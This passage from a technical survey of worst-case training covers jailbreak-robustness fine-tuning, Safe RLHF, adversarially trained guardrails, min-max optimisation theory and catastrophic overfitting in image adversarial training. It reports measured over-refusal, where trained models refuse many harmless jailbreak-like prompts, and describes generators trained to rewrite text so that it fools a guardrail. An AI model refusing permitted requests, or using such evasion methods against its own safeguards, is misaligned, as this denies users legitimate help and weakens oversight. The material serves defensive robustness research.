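Llama-3-8B gave both harmful and harmless replies to 2,388 prompts. Gupta and colleagues trained one model on the hardest half of these prompts and another on a random half, using one of the original model's harmless replies as the target for each prompt. Prompts in the hardest half have a hardness of at least about 0.094, or 6 harmful replies in 64.

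Selecting the hardest half resembles CVaR with $\alpha = 0.5$, which counts only the worst half of cases. But CVaR would reselect the cases as the model changed, while Gupta and colleagues scored them once. They also dropped the five prompts that always produced a harmful reply, which CVaR would have selected first, because there was no harmless reply to learn from. The random half isn't a pure average-case baseline either, because every prompt in it had already produced at least one harmful reply.

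They then repeated both runs with an equal number of harmless lookalikes mixed in. These are long role-play or hypothetical prompts that read like jailbreaks but ask for something harmless, each paired with a helpful reply.

| Training data | 8B: ASR | 8B: lookalikes refused | 8B: plain harmless prompts refused | 3B: ASR | 3B: lookalikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% | 20.1% | 14.3% |
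| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% | 1.1% | 90.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% | 0.9% | 91.4% |
| Hardest half plus lookalikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% | 3.4% | 66.2% |
| Random half plus lookalikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% | 6.8% | 52.4% |

Without the lookalikes in training, selection hardly mattered. Training on either half brought ASR close to zero but made the model refuse most harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. The 8B model also refused about a third of plain harmless prompts. Fine-tuning itself accounts for only a small part of this, since the 8B model refused 32.4% of the lookalikes when trained on the same number of ordinary harmless prompts instead.

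With the lookalikes, training on the hardest half of the prompts gave better protection than training on a random half, but caused more unnecessary refusals. Suppose 1,000 people send jailbreaks to the 8B model and another 1,000 send harmless lookalikes. If the model was trained on the hardest prompts instead of random ones, it gives 28 fewer harmful replies but refuses 190 more harmless users, or about seven for each harmful reply prevented. If lookalikes are ten times as common as attacks, that rises to nearly 70. This tradeoff may be justified when the attacks ask about a biological weapon, but probably not when they ask for a rude joke.

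The random half did worse on a second collection of attacks. The original 8B model had an ASR of 3.2%, compared with 4.4% after training on the random half with lookalikes and 2.9% after training on the hardest half with lookalikes. So the model trained on the random half had a higher ASR than the original, and it also refused more harmless lookalikes.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that the random half did better on lookalikes because it includes easier prompts, which teach finer distinctions. The choice of harmful prompts affected harmless users less than the inclusion of harmless examples did. On the 8B model, adding lookalikes to the hardest half cut lookalike refusals by 35 points, and switching from the hardest half to the random half cut them by another 19. But even the best of these models refused more lookalikes than the original model.

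### A limit on expected harm

Under a constrained objective, training stops rewarding extra caution once the model is safe enough. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied such an objective to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns to predict which replies people prefer and the chatbot then learns to produce replies with high predicted reward. Dai, Pan and colleagues asked people to judge helpfulness and harm separately, then trained a reward model $R$ for helpfulness and a cost model $C$ for harm. A positive cost means the reply is harmful.

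They started from a worst-case requirement, a limit on every reply $y$ to every prompt $x$:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\,[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x,y) \le 0 \;\text{ for all } x, y.$$

Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for every possible reply, so they replaced it with a limit on the average, $\mathbb{E}\,[C(x,y)] + d \le 0$, where $d$ sets how strict the limit is. Training then solves

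$$\min_\theta\; \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; -\mathbb{E}\,[R(x,y)] + \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}\,[C(x,y)] + d\big).$$

Once the model is within the limit, the multiplier $\lambda$ falls, and an unhelpful refusal then loses reward without serving any purpose.

After three rounds of training, the share of harmful replies from Alpaca-7B fell from 53.1% to 2.5%, and human judges rated the final model much more helpful than the original. Dai and colleagues compared the multiplier with seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. The lowest and highest weights improved one goal at the expense of the other, and the two moderate ones gave smaller improvements than the multiplier. The multiplier also did better in a small classifier experiment by Ramirez and colleagues.

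From the second round on, the method included attack search, in which researchers looked for prompts that broke the current model and added them to the training data. The helpfulness ratings came from comparing replies, so they don't measure how often the model refused harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

A limit on the average cost also lets very safe replies offset harmful ones. If three replies have costs of −3, −3 and 2, the average is −1.3, which satisfies a limit of zero even though one reply is harmful. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) replaces each cost with $\max(C, 0)$, so the same replies count as 0, 0 and 2 and exceed the limit. In its experiment, about a third of the samples in each batch were still unsafe near the end of Safe RLHF training, compared with a few under the stricter objective. This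 result favours the stricter objective on safety, but neither objective includes a search for attacks.

Later methods tighten the limit on average cost in other ways. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee about how likely the trained model is to meet its limit, and proposes a version that does. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another successor to Safe RLHF that limits the whole distribution of costs instead of the mean.

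We found no test from 2025 or 2026 that directly compares Safe RLHF with attack-driven min-max training, though one may exist. The two approaches used different starting models, data and tests, so the 2.5% here can't be compared with R2D2's figures.

### When the adversary also writes harmless examples

Min-max training doesn't have to make a chatbot less helpful. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), an attacker and a defender learned together. Compared with training the defender against a fixed attacker, this improved safety by a further 17% and raised the defender's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness. But that score doesn't measure how often the defender refuses harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. *CHASE* (2026), which also trains an attacker and a defender by reinforcement learning, found that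 its defender's refusals on XSTest varied systematically by prompt type, and attributes this pattern to the attacks seen in training.

A more direct remedy is to let the adversary write harmless examples too. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, which appeared at the AISTATS conference in 2026, did this for a guardrail, a small separate model that labels text as safe or unsafe. A generator $G$ rewrites a text with known label $y$ in English, French, German or Spanish, and tries to make the guardrail mislabel the result $\tilde{x}$:

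$$\min_\theta\; \max_G\; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x} \sim G}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid \tilde{x})\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, G_0).$$

The last term penalizes the generator's distance from its starting point $G_0$. In each round, the generator writes eight versions of each text, the guardrail trains again with its mistakes added to the data, and the generator learns to prefer the versions that fooled the guardrail. Because the texts include harmless ones, a guardrail that calls everything unsafe does badly under this objective, though it would do well against an adversary that only writes attacks.

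The resulting guardrail has 0.5 billion parameters. Its average F1 score on six English benchmarks was 74.9%, compared with 63.4% for LlamaGuard3, a guardrail with 8 billion. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are really unsafe with the share of unsafe texts that the guardrail flags, so false alarms lower it. On XSTest, however, the larger model won by 88.4% to 82.3%. That is the benchmark built to expose false alarms, although missed harmful prompts could also explain the lower score. (With 200 unsafe prompts out of 450, flagging everything would score about 62%.)

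The result may favor min-max training, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the objective. LlamaGuard3 had different training data, and the gains over training on the guardrail's original data coincided with a large shift away from English, which made up 81% of that data but only 13% of the first round of generated text. Performance in Spanish and German improved especially strongly. Adding ordinary translations might have produced much of the same improvement.

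Deng and colleagues prove that the game converges if $\beta$ is large enough, but this doesn't settle the matter either, because a large $\beta$ keeps the generator close to its starting point. In the limit, the guardrail minimizes its average loss on text from a generator that isn't optimized to fool it.

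## Why is the min-max problem hard to optimise?

A worst-case objective is hard to optimise because any change to the model can change which case is worst. An update that helps against one attack may make another more damaging. A model and an adversary that learn together can also circle the solution without reaching it. When the adversary searches a space as irregular as that of altered images, nobody has an efficient general method for finding even a locally stable solution. The problem is much easier when the adversary only chooses weights for a few groups or a multiplier for a constraint. Better optimisation helps some worst-case methods, mainly in certified training, but many others lost to simpler methods even though they reached a low worst-case loss on the training data.

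### Two players and a product

Suppose one player chooses a number $x$ to make the product $xy$ as small as possible, while another chooses $y$ to make it as large as possible. The solution is $x = y = 0$, where neither can gain by moving alone. The slope of the product is $y$ in the $x$ direction and $x$ in the $y$ direction, so if both players take gradient steps of size $\eta$ at the same time, the updates are

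$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\, y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta\, x_t.$$

Squaring and adding these gives $x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = (1+\eta^2)(x_t^2 + y_t^2)$. With $\eta = 0.1$, each step multiplies the distance from the solution by $\sqrt{1.01}$. Starting from (1, 0), the players move to (1, 0.1) and then (0.99, 0.2). After 1,000 steps they have gone round the solution about 16 times and are about 145 times as far from it as when they started. Smaller steps slow the spiral, but *A Robust Framework for Analyzing Gradient-Based Dynamics in Bilinear Games* (2020) notes that the method diverges at every learning rate.

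Small changes to the algorithm fix this. If the players take turns, so that $y$ responds to the new $x$, they circle zero at a nearly constant distance, and the average of the points they visit approaches zero. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (Nan, Iyengar and colleagues, 2025) studies games in which each player chooses probabilities for a list of options. It proves that if some solution gives every option a positive probability, the error of the average falls in proportion to $1/T$ after $T$ rounds. The usual guarantee for simultaneous steps is $1/\sqrt{T}$, under which guaranteeing a tenfold reduction in error takes 100 times as many rounds, compared with 10 times as many at the $1/T$ rate.

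In the extragradient method, each player takes a trial step, measures the gradient there, then returns and uses that gradient for the real step. On the product with $\eta = 0.1$, this multiplies the squared distance by $(1-0.01)^2 + 0.01 = 0.9901$, so 1,000 steps shrink the distance about 145-fold. The method needs two gradient calculations per step. Optimistic methods need only one, because they use the previous gradient to predict the next. *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* (2019) describes proofs that both methods converge at a geometric rate on games of this type.

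The spiral is a danger mainly for methods such as RARL and R2D2, whose adversary carries over from one update to the next. The usual adversary for images starts afresh at each update. An exact inner search removes the spiral. If $y$ is always the worst choice between −1 and 1 for the current $x$, the first player faces the loss $|x|$, and steps of 0.1 move $x$ towards zero and then back and forth across it, staying within 0.1. However, an exact search does not determine how to update the model once the adversary has found its attack.

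### Danskin's theorem and its misuse

Write $\phi(\theta) = \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\delta)$ for the worst-case loss of a model with parameters $\theta$. Danskin's theorem gives its slope when the parameters move in a direction $\gamma$:

$$D_\gamma\, \phi(\theta) = \max_{\delta \in S^*(\theta)} \langle \gamma, \nabla_\theta L(\theta,\delta) \rangle.$$

Here $S^*(\theta)$ is the set of attacks with the highest loss. The theorem also requires $S$ to be closed and bounded, and the loss and its gradient to be continuous. If a single attack is worst, the gradient of the worst-case loss is the gradient of the loss on that attack, which justifies training on it. If several attacks tie, a small step is sure to lower the worst-case loss only if it lowers the loss on all of them.

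Mądry and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion, that a nonzero gradient at any worst attack gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) shows that this is false. Cevher, who co-wrote that paper, gives a counterexample in his lecture slides, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, using the same product $xy$ as before. At $x = 0$, every $y$ between −1 and 1 gives the same loss, so each is a worst attack. Picking $y = 1$ gives a slope of 1, so a descent step makes $x$ negative and the worst-case loss $|x|$ goes up.

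In that example $x = 0$ was already the best answer, but the same failure can happen where improvement is possible. Suppose a model has parameters $a$ and $b$, both starting at 0, and its loss is $3a + b$ under one attack and $-a + b$ under another, so the two attacks tie at the start. A gradient step of size $t$ on the first loss lowers $a$ by $3t$ and $b$ by $t$. The first loss falls by $10t$ but the second rises by $2t$, so the worst-case loss rises however small the step. Mixing the two gradients in proportions of 1/4 and 3/4 gives a step that lowers only $b$, and both losses fall by $t$. Latorre and colleagues' method, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), looks for such a mixture. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that DDi works from a finite set of attacks on the same input.

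Exact ties may be rare, but near ties cause problems too. If the loss on the second attack starts 0.01 lower, any step larger than 0.005 still raises the worst-case loss. Near ties seem to be common. Cevher shows that searches from different starting points on the same image find clearly different attacks with similarly high losses.

*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that training can also stop altogether when the search returns an attack that isn't the worst, because the gradient there can be zero. In the product game, an adversary that returned $y = 0$ would leave $x$ where it was, however large $|x|$ might be. Mądry and colleagues partly answered this by noting that a step on any image that fools the network lowers the loss on that image, even if it isn't the worst one. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019)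 also accepts that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to an inexact search, but observes that adversarial training still gives good robustness to the kind of perturbation used in training.

Correcting the error in the theory behind PGD training hasn't yet produced a better method for ordinary networks. On CIFAR-10, DDi made networks robust faster early in training and was more stable than training on a single PGD attack. But PGD still did better on networks with two standard components, ReLU activations and batch normalisation, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory can't explain why.

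### How hard is the general problem?

A network's loss isn't convex in its weights, and it has many peaks as a function of the pixels. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) studies how hard it can be to find even a local solution to such problems, which is a pair $(x, y)$ at which neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by moving a distance of at most $\delta$.

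A global solution of this kind may not exist. Take $(x-y)^2$ with both numbers between 0 and 1. The minimising player does best by setting $x$ equal to $y$, and the maximising player does best by setting $y$ as far from $x$ as possible, so no pair is optimal for both. The choice $x = 1/2$ still gives the lowest worst-case loss, 1/4. Checking this requires the true maximum over $y$, which is easy to find here but generally infeasible to find for images.

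If $\delta$ is small enough relative to $\varepsilon$, a local solution always exists, but Daskalakis and colleagues prove that finding it is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems, most famously computing a Nash equilibrium, that always have a solution but for which nobody has found a fast general method. They also prove, without relying on any unproved assumption, that any algorithm that learns about the function only through its values and gradients must, on some problems, make a number of evaluations that grows exponentially with the number of variables. By contrast, finding a local minimum takes a number of evaluations proportional to $L/\varepsilon$, where $L$ limits how quickly the gradient can change, regardless of the number of variables.

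The proof didn't at first cover adversarial training, because it makes one player's allowed moves depend on the other's position, while the allowed pixel changes don't depend on the network's weights. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) closed this gap by proving that the problem is still PPAD-hard when each variable can take any value between 0 and 1. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) proved hardness even for bilinear functions, such as $xy$, when the constraints are linked and differ between the players.

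Bernasconi and Castiglioni also explain why descent-ascent tends to cycle. When gradient descent minimises a single loss, each sufficiently small step lowers that loss, so the algorithm can't return to where it started. Descent-ascent has no quantity that always improves in this way. However, these results concern worst-case functions, and real networks may be much easier to optimise. Mądry and colleagues saw the adversarial loss fall steadily during training.

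The problem is also far easier if the inner maximisation is concave, so it has no separate peaks where a search could get stuck. Group DRO and CVaR both qualify because their objectives are linear in the weights on groups or examples. *A Single-Loop Method with Optimal Leading-Order Oracle Complexity* (Zhang, Xu and So, 2026) gives the best current rates for smooth losses with exact gradients, and proves that no method in a broad class can improve on them by more than a constant factor. In every row of the table except the last, $\varepsilon$ measures how far a smoothed version of the worst-case loss is from being flat.

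| Inner problem | Example | Gradient evaluations | Cost of halving $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly concave (curved downwards everywhere) | Group weights with a penalty on uneven weights | order $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | 4 times as many |
| Concave | Group DRO, CVaR | order $\varepsilon^{-3}$ | 8 times as many |
| Neither | Adversarial images | no known polynomial method for a local solution | unknown |

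An earlier guarantee for simple descent-ascent with two different step sizes was of order $\varepsilon^{-6}$ evaluations, so halving $\varepsilon$ could take 64 times as many. The new method needs only order $\varepsilon^{-5/2}$ evaluations in the concave case if researchers accept a pair at which both players' slopes are nearly zero.

### One case per batch

These rates assume exact gradients, but training normally estimates gradients from small random batches. This works well for an average loss because the mean over a batch is an unbiased estimate of the mean over the whole dataset, but a maximum is harder to estimate. In *The Simulacrum*, Montero-Manso and Scharth (2026) train networks to forecast time series from many simulated processes. They warn that minimising the largest error in a batch is unstable because only one process contributes to each update. With a batch of 64, the network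 would learn nothing directly from the other 63 processes.

A batch also tends to miss the worst cases. Suppose 1% of cases have a loss of 1 and the rest have a loss of 0, so that CVaR with $\alpha = 0.01$ is 1. A batch of 10 contains a bad case less than 10% of the time, so the CVaR computed within a batch averages 0.096. The average rises to 0.63 for batches of 100, and is still only 0.88 for batches of 1,000.

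Levy and colleagues prove that, for the DRO objectives they study, the average mini-batch estimate never exceeds the true objective. For CVaR, each batch sets its own threshold for the worst fraction $\alpha$ of losses, which can only lower the average estimate. With batches of size $n$, the bias is at most of order $1/\sqrt{\alpha n}$. This bound is largest when $\alpha$ is small and CVaR focuses on rare cases, which are often the reason for using it.

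Writing CVaR with an explicit threshold $\tau$, shared by all batches and trained along with the model, avoids the bias because the objective becomes an ordinary average. But the gradients are very noisy. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and batches of 100, only about one case per batch is above the threshold, and its gradient is multiplied by 100. For convex losses, the bound on the computation this method needs grows as $1/\alpha^2$, compared with $1/\alpha$ for Levy and colleagues' best method.

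In experiments with linear classifiers on handwritten and typed digits and on ImageNet, the bias from using batches mattered less than the noise. The bias was negligible even with 10 examples per batch, and a more elaborate estimator that removed nearly all of it did worse because its gradients varied more. Bias is therefore a weak explanation for CVaR's poor results elsewhere, unless the cases that matter are much rarer than the ones in these tests.

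### Smoothing the maximum

A common remedy for the problem of one case per batch is to replace the maximum of $J$ losses $r_1,\dots,r_J$ with

$$\frac{1}{\psi}\log \sum_{j=1}^{J} e^{\psi r_j}.$$

This "log-sum-exp" is never below the true maximum and exceeds it by at most $(\log J)/\psi$. Its gradient is a weighted average of all $J$ gradients, with weights proportional to $e^{\psi r_j}$. For losses of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2 with $\psi = 10$, the weights are about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.0002, so the two hardest cases determine almost all of the update. With $\psi = 1$ they are 0.42, 0.38 and 0.19, which is closer to average-case training. Group DRO's weights similarly rise exponentially with the losses, but they accumulate over many steps.

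Smoothing also helps when attacks are tied. In the earlier example, it would give the two attacks equal weight. The first update would lower the loss on the first attack and leave the second unchanged, so the weight would then shift towards the second.

Montero-Manso and Scharth trained a network on a smoothed maximum of the error, using short simulated series governed by one parameter between 0 and 1. Its peak error across parameter values was lower than that of networks trained for low average error or low bias, and of two standard statistical estimators. Its errors were also more even, though they still peaked at both ends and in the middle of the range. The experiment shows that training on a smoothed worst-case objective can reduce the worst-case error, but it doesn't measure how much of the gain came from smoothing. To control bias, they penalised the average squared bias, which they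 consider more stable to optimise than the worst case.

Log-sum-exp computed on a batch is still biased, because the logarithm is outside the sum. Gladin, Kroshnin and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Stochastic Optimization of LogSumExp*, replace it with an objective that is an average over cases $z$:

$$\min_{\tau}\; \tau - 1 + \frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\log\big(1 + \rho\, e^{\ell(\theta; z) - \tau}\big)\Big].$$

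A randomly drawn case now gives an unbiased gradient, and no case can count more than $1/\rho$ times as much as in ordinary training. This cap works like the one in CVaR, and CVaR and log-sum-exp are both limiting cases of the same family. The cap also prevents the overflow that raw exponentials can cause, since $e^{89}$ is too large for a standard 32-bit float. But the designer has to choose $\rho$, and a smaller value, though closer to the original objective, allows larger, noisier gradients and so weakens the convergence guarantee.

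### Why multipliers are easier than adversaries

A Lagrangian is also a saddle-point problem, but its inner maximisation is over one multiplier per constraint, while an image adversary's is over 3,072 colour values for each CIFAR-10 picture. The Lagrangian is linear in $\lambda$, so the multiplier's gradient is the measured violation, $g(\theta) - \epsilon$, and a batch gives an unbiased estimate of it if $g$ is an average. If the designer caps the multiplier, the problem is in the concave row of the table.

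But linearity doesn't rule out a spiral, since $xy$ is linear in $y$ too. What usually prevents one is curvature in the main objective. Suppose the task is to minimise $c\theta^2/2$ subject to $\theta \ge 1$. The Lagrangian is

$$\frac{c\,\theta^2}{2} + \lambda(1-\theta),$$

and its solution is $\theta = 1$, $\lambda = c$. If $\theta$ and $\lambda$ take simultaneous steps of size $\eta$ near this point, and $c$ is below 2, the distance changes in the long run by a factor of $\sqrt{1 - \eta c + \eta^2}$ per step. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $c = 1$, it shrinks by about 4.6% a step. With $c = 0.05$ it grows by about 0.25%, and with $c = 0$ the growth is the same as for $xy$. The method converges only if the curvature $c$ is larger than the step size, so a smaller step can help here, as it couldn't in the product game.

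A multiplier can therefore still oscillate when the main objective is nearly flat in the direction the constraint controls, or when the multiplier's step size is too large. This fits the swings around the cost limit in safe reinforcement learning, where noisy cost estimates and slow policy updates probably add to them. The multiplier can also cycle when no single model is exactly at the limit, as in the earlier three-model example.

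An objective with few multipliers can still be hard to optimise, depending on how they enter it. Levy and colleagues discuss a form of DRO that limits the squared difference between the adversary's weights and equal weights. Its dual form adds one multiplier for this limit, but the loss is divided by that multiplier, so gradients can become very large when it is near zero. Earlier researchers reported that the direct method failed to converge. Levy and colleagues avoided this problem by searching over ranges of the multiplier, but their bound on the computation required is of order $\varepsilon^{-3}$, compared with $\varepsilon^{-2}$ for CVaR.

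### Which reversals could a better optimiser remove?

An optimisation failure should show up in the worst-case loss on the training data. If the simpler method's model has a lower worst-case loss there than the worst-case method's model, the worst-case optimiser has missed a better solution that it could have found. If the worst-case method's model has the lower worst-case loss in training but the higher one on new data, a better optimiser won't help and may make performance on new data worse.

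Certified training is the clearest case of a failed search, since loose bounds trained better networks than tighter ones, and smoother combinations of bounds did better still. A failed search may also partly explain why M2TD3 outperformed RARL, since M2TD3 keeps several candidates for the worst-case physics. It may also help explain why CVaR did worse than Just Train Twice, since CVaR's set of hard examples changes at every step.

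Some direct evidence suggests that better optimisers help. *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training* found that adversarial training produces larger and more variable gradients than ordinary training, which slows the standard optimiser. Its alternative, ENGM, regulates how much each example contributes to an update. ENGM improved many versions of adversarial training and reduced robust overfitting. Better algorithms can also narrow the gap when a worst-case objective loses because it needs more compute. In Levy and colleagues' experiments, mini-batch methods needed 9 to 36 times fewer gradient evaluations than methods that use the whole dataset at every step, and DRO generalised better than ERM.

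Many other reversals would remain even if the min-max problem were easier to optimise. Group DRO had almost no training loss left to reduce when it tied with ERM on the celebrity photographs, and robust overfitting happens while the adversarial training loss is still falling. For chatbots, a stronger search around the same prompts wouldn't have covered the natural-looking requests that were missing from training.

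Changing what the adversary optimises can also prevent robust overfitting. The usual adversary maximises cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Suppose one attack gives three classes probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, where the first class is correct, and another gives them 0.40, 0.60 and 0. The first attack has the higher loss, 1.08 against 0.92, but only the second causes a misclassification. Cevher presents a method called BETA, whose adversary looks for the wrong class that it can push furthest above the correct one. The network still trains on cross-entropy, so its objective and the adversary's are no longer exact opposites. On CIFAR-10, robust overfitting occurred in training against the usual adversary but not against BETA's.

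## Why do models overfit to the adversary they train against?

Adversarial training lowers the loss on the attacks the inner adversary finds, and a model can achieve that without becoming robust. It can learn a defence that works only against those attacks, or it can change so that the adversary no longer finds the damaging ones. The clearest examples are image classifiers trained against a one-step attack. Within one pass through the data, their accuracy under a stronger attack can fall from 40% to zero while their accuracy under the training attack doubles. Simulated robots and Go programs that trained against one learned opponent at a time have also lost to different opponents. More varied adversaries often reduce the problem, but they didn't eliminate it in any of the experiments below.

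### Overfitting to images and overfitting to attacks

For a fixed set of training images, let $L_{\max}(\theta)$ be the mean loss under the worst allowed attack on each image, and $L_A(\theta)$ the mean loss under the attacks that the inner adversary $A$ actually finds. Then

$$L_A(\theta) = L_{\max}(\theta) - G_A(\theta),$$

where $G_A$ is the loss that the adversary misses, which is never negative. Training can only see $L_A$. It can lower it by lowering $L_{\max}$, which is the aim, or by raising $G_A$. A network with $L_A = 0.3$ looks better than one with $L_A = 0.5$, but if the adversary misses 4.0 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, the true worst-case losses are 4.3 and 0.6.

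In robust overfitting, the network still resists attacks on its training images, whereas a network that has overfitted to the adversary fails even on those images under a different attack. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) found that networks protected against overfitting to the adversary still became slightly less robust on test images when they trained for longer, which suggests that each problem needs its own remedy. The two may still have a common cause, since *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) argues that in both cases the network forgets features that several classes share.

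### Training against a single step

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient once and moves every pixel value as far as the limit allows:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x \ell(\theta; x, y).$$

After Mądry and colleagues failed with one-step training, most researchers considered FGSM too weak to train against. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, made it work with a small change. They started from a random point in the allowed set, took one step of 10/255, and reduced any change larger than 8/255 to that limit. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10. The test attack takes 50 steps from each of ten random starting points.

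| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 10/255 from a random point | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 16/255 from a random point | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
| Seven steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 minutes |

When both methods use the same faster learning schedule and low-precision arithmetic, seven-step PGD training beats one-step training by 4.6 points, as the last row shows. Wong and colleagues concluded that the two are equally effective because they compared their 46.1% with the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported, but that older figure came from a different network and a weaker test. One-step training takes less than a fifth as long, so it is still a good trade-off. On handwritten digits, the two methods performed about equally well.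 An exact verification method proved 96.8% of test images safe after one-step training and 96.7% after PGD training, at a small radius.

The zeros in the table come from what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. The network is reasonably robust for part of the run, then loses all its robustness to multi-step attacks within one or two epochs (passes through the training data). They rescued some runs by testing a single batch of training images with a five-step attack and stopping when accuracy dropped. In the first row, this gave 38.9% robust accuracy, but clean accuracy was only 71.1% at that point.

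### When the loss stops being linear

FGSM finds the worst allowed image exactly if the gradient is the same everywhere in the allowed set, because the loss then rises in a straight line all the way to the limit. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how close a network comes to this with its gradient alignment,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x \ell(\theta;x,y),\; \nabla_x \ell(\theta;x+\eta,y)\big)\Big],$$

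where $\eta$ is a random allowed change. A value of 1 means that the gradient points the same way throughout, and a value near 0 means that the gradients at two nearby points are almost unrelated.

In the FGSM run on CIFAR-10, robustness collapsed at about epoch 23. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, and gradient alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% above the loss under FGSM, so the one-step attack had been nearly as effective as PGD at maximizing the loss.

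Suppose the loss on an image is 1.0. In the direction of the gradient, it rises to 3.0 at a shift of 4/255, then drops to 0.2 at 8/255. FGSM jumps to 8/255, where the loss is only 0.2, so training doesn't correct the peak at 4/255. An attack with steps of 2/255 climbs to that peak and stays near it. Wong and colleagues saw signs of this in their collapsed networks, where successful attacks tended to lie further inside the allowed set than for healthy networks.

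Andriushchenko and Flammarion also produced the collapse in a network with a single layer of four filters, so it doesn't require a deep network. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified small amounts of noise. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

Wong and colleagues suggested that the random start helps by making the attacks more diverse. Without it, FGSM changes every value by exactly the limit, so the network never trains on smaller changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by making ten-step PGD also change every value by the full limit. The network reached 50.6% robust accuracy, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD, so that kind of diversity made no difference. They argue that the random start helps because it shortens the average perturbation to the equivalent of about 7/255, over which the loss is closer to linear.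 With early stopping, FGSM with a fixed step of 7/255 and no randomness reached 45.4%, compared with 45.6% for the random version.

### Keeping the gradient aligned

The remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss equal to one minus the gradient alignment, multiplied by a fixed weight. It needs no further search because it only compares the gradient at the image with the gradient at one random point nearby. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the end of training, averaged over five runs.

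| Training method | Radius 8/255 | Radius 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with a random start | 45.1% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.6% | 28.9% |
| Two-step PGD | 48.4% | 9.9% |
| Ten-step PGD | 50.0% | 33.2% |

At the larger radius, only the GradAlign penalty kept one-step training from collapsing. Even two-step PGD collapsed in some runs there, so the problem isn't limited to one-step attacks. At the usual radius, GradAlign is harder to recommend because it makes FGSM training about three times slower, while two-step PGD needs only about one and a half times as many gradient computations as FGSM and was slightly more robust.

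### One-step training in 2025 and 2026

*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty fast methods using the same network, data and training schedule, with three runs each. On CIFAR-10, PGD training with averaged weights reached 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack in 7,027 seconds. The best one-step methods came within half a point in less than half the time. One of them, LIET, which Pan had co-developed, scored 50.0% in 2,605 seconds. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, LIET matched PGD (19.9% against 19.8%) in 40% of the time. GradAlign took longer than PGD on that dataset and was less robust.

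Some fast methods are still unreliable. FGSM with a random start averaged 43.1% on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 5.3 points, and another method averaged 32.5% with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. A single training run could therefore produce either a robust network or a useless one.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) attributes the overfitting to gradients that concentrate in a small part of the image. Its method adapts the shape of the attack to that concentration, which adds only 2% to the computation needed for FGSM training. With a noisy start and a consistency term, the method reached 49.6% in Pan and Yao's benchmark. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the attack pattern to a backdoor trigger that the network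 learns to recognise.

In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) tracked the collapse by saving the network's weights every 100 batches, along with a running average of recent weights. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights' PGD accuracy stayed at 44–46% throughout. Pan then evaluated networks along straight lines between the averaged and current weights. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along these lines, but about three quarters of the robustness disappeared on those that ended in a collapsed network.

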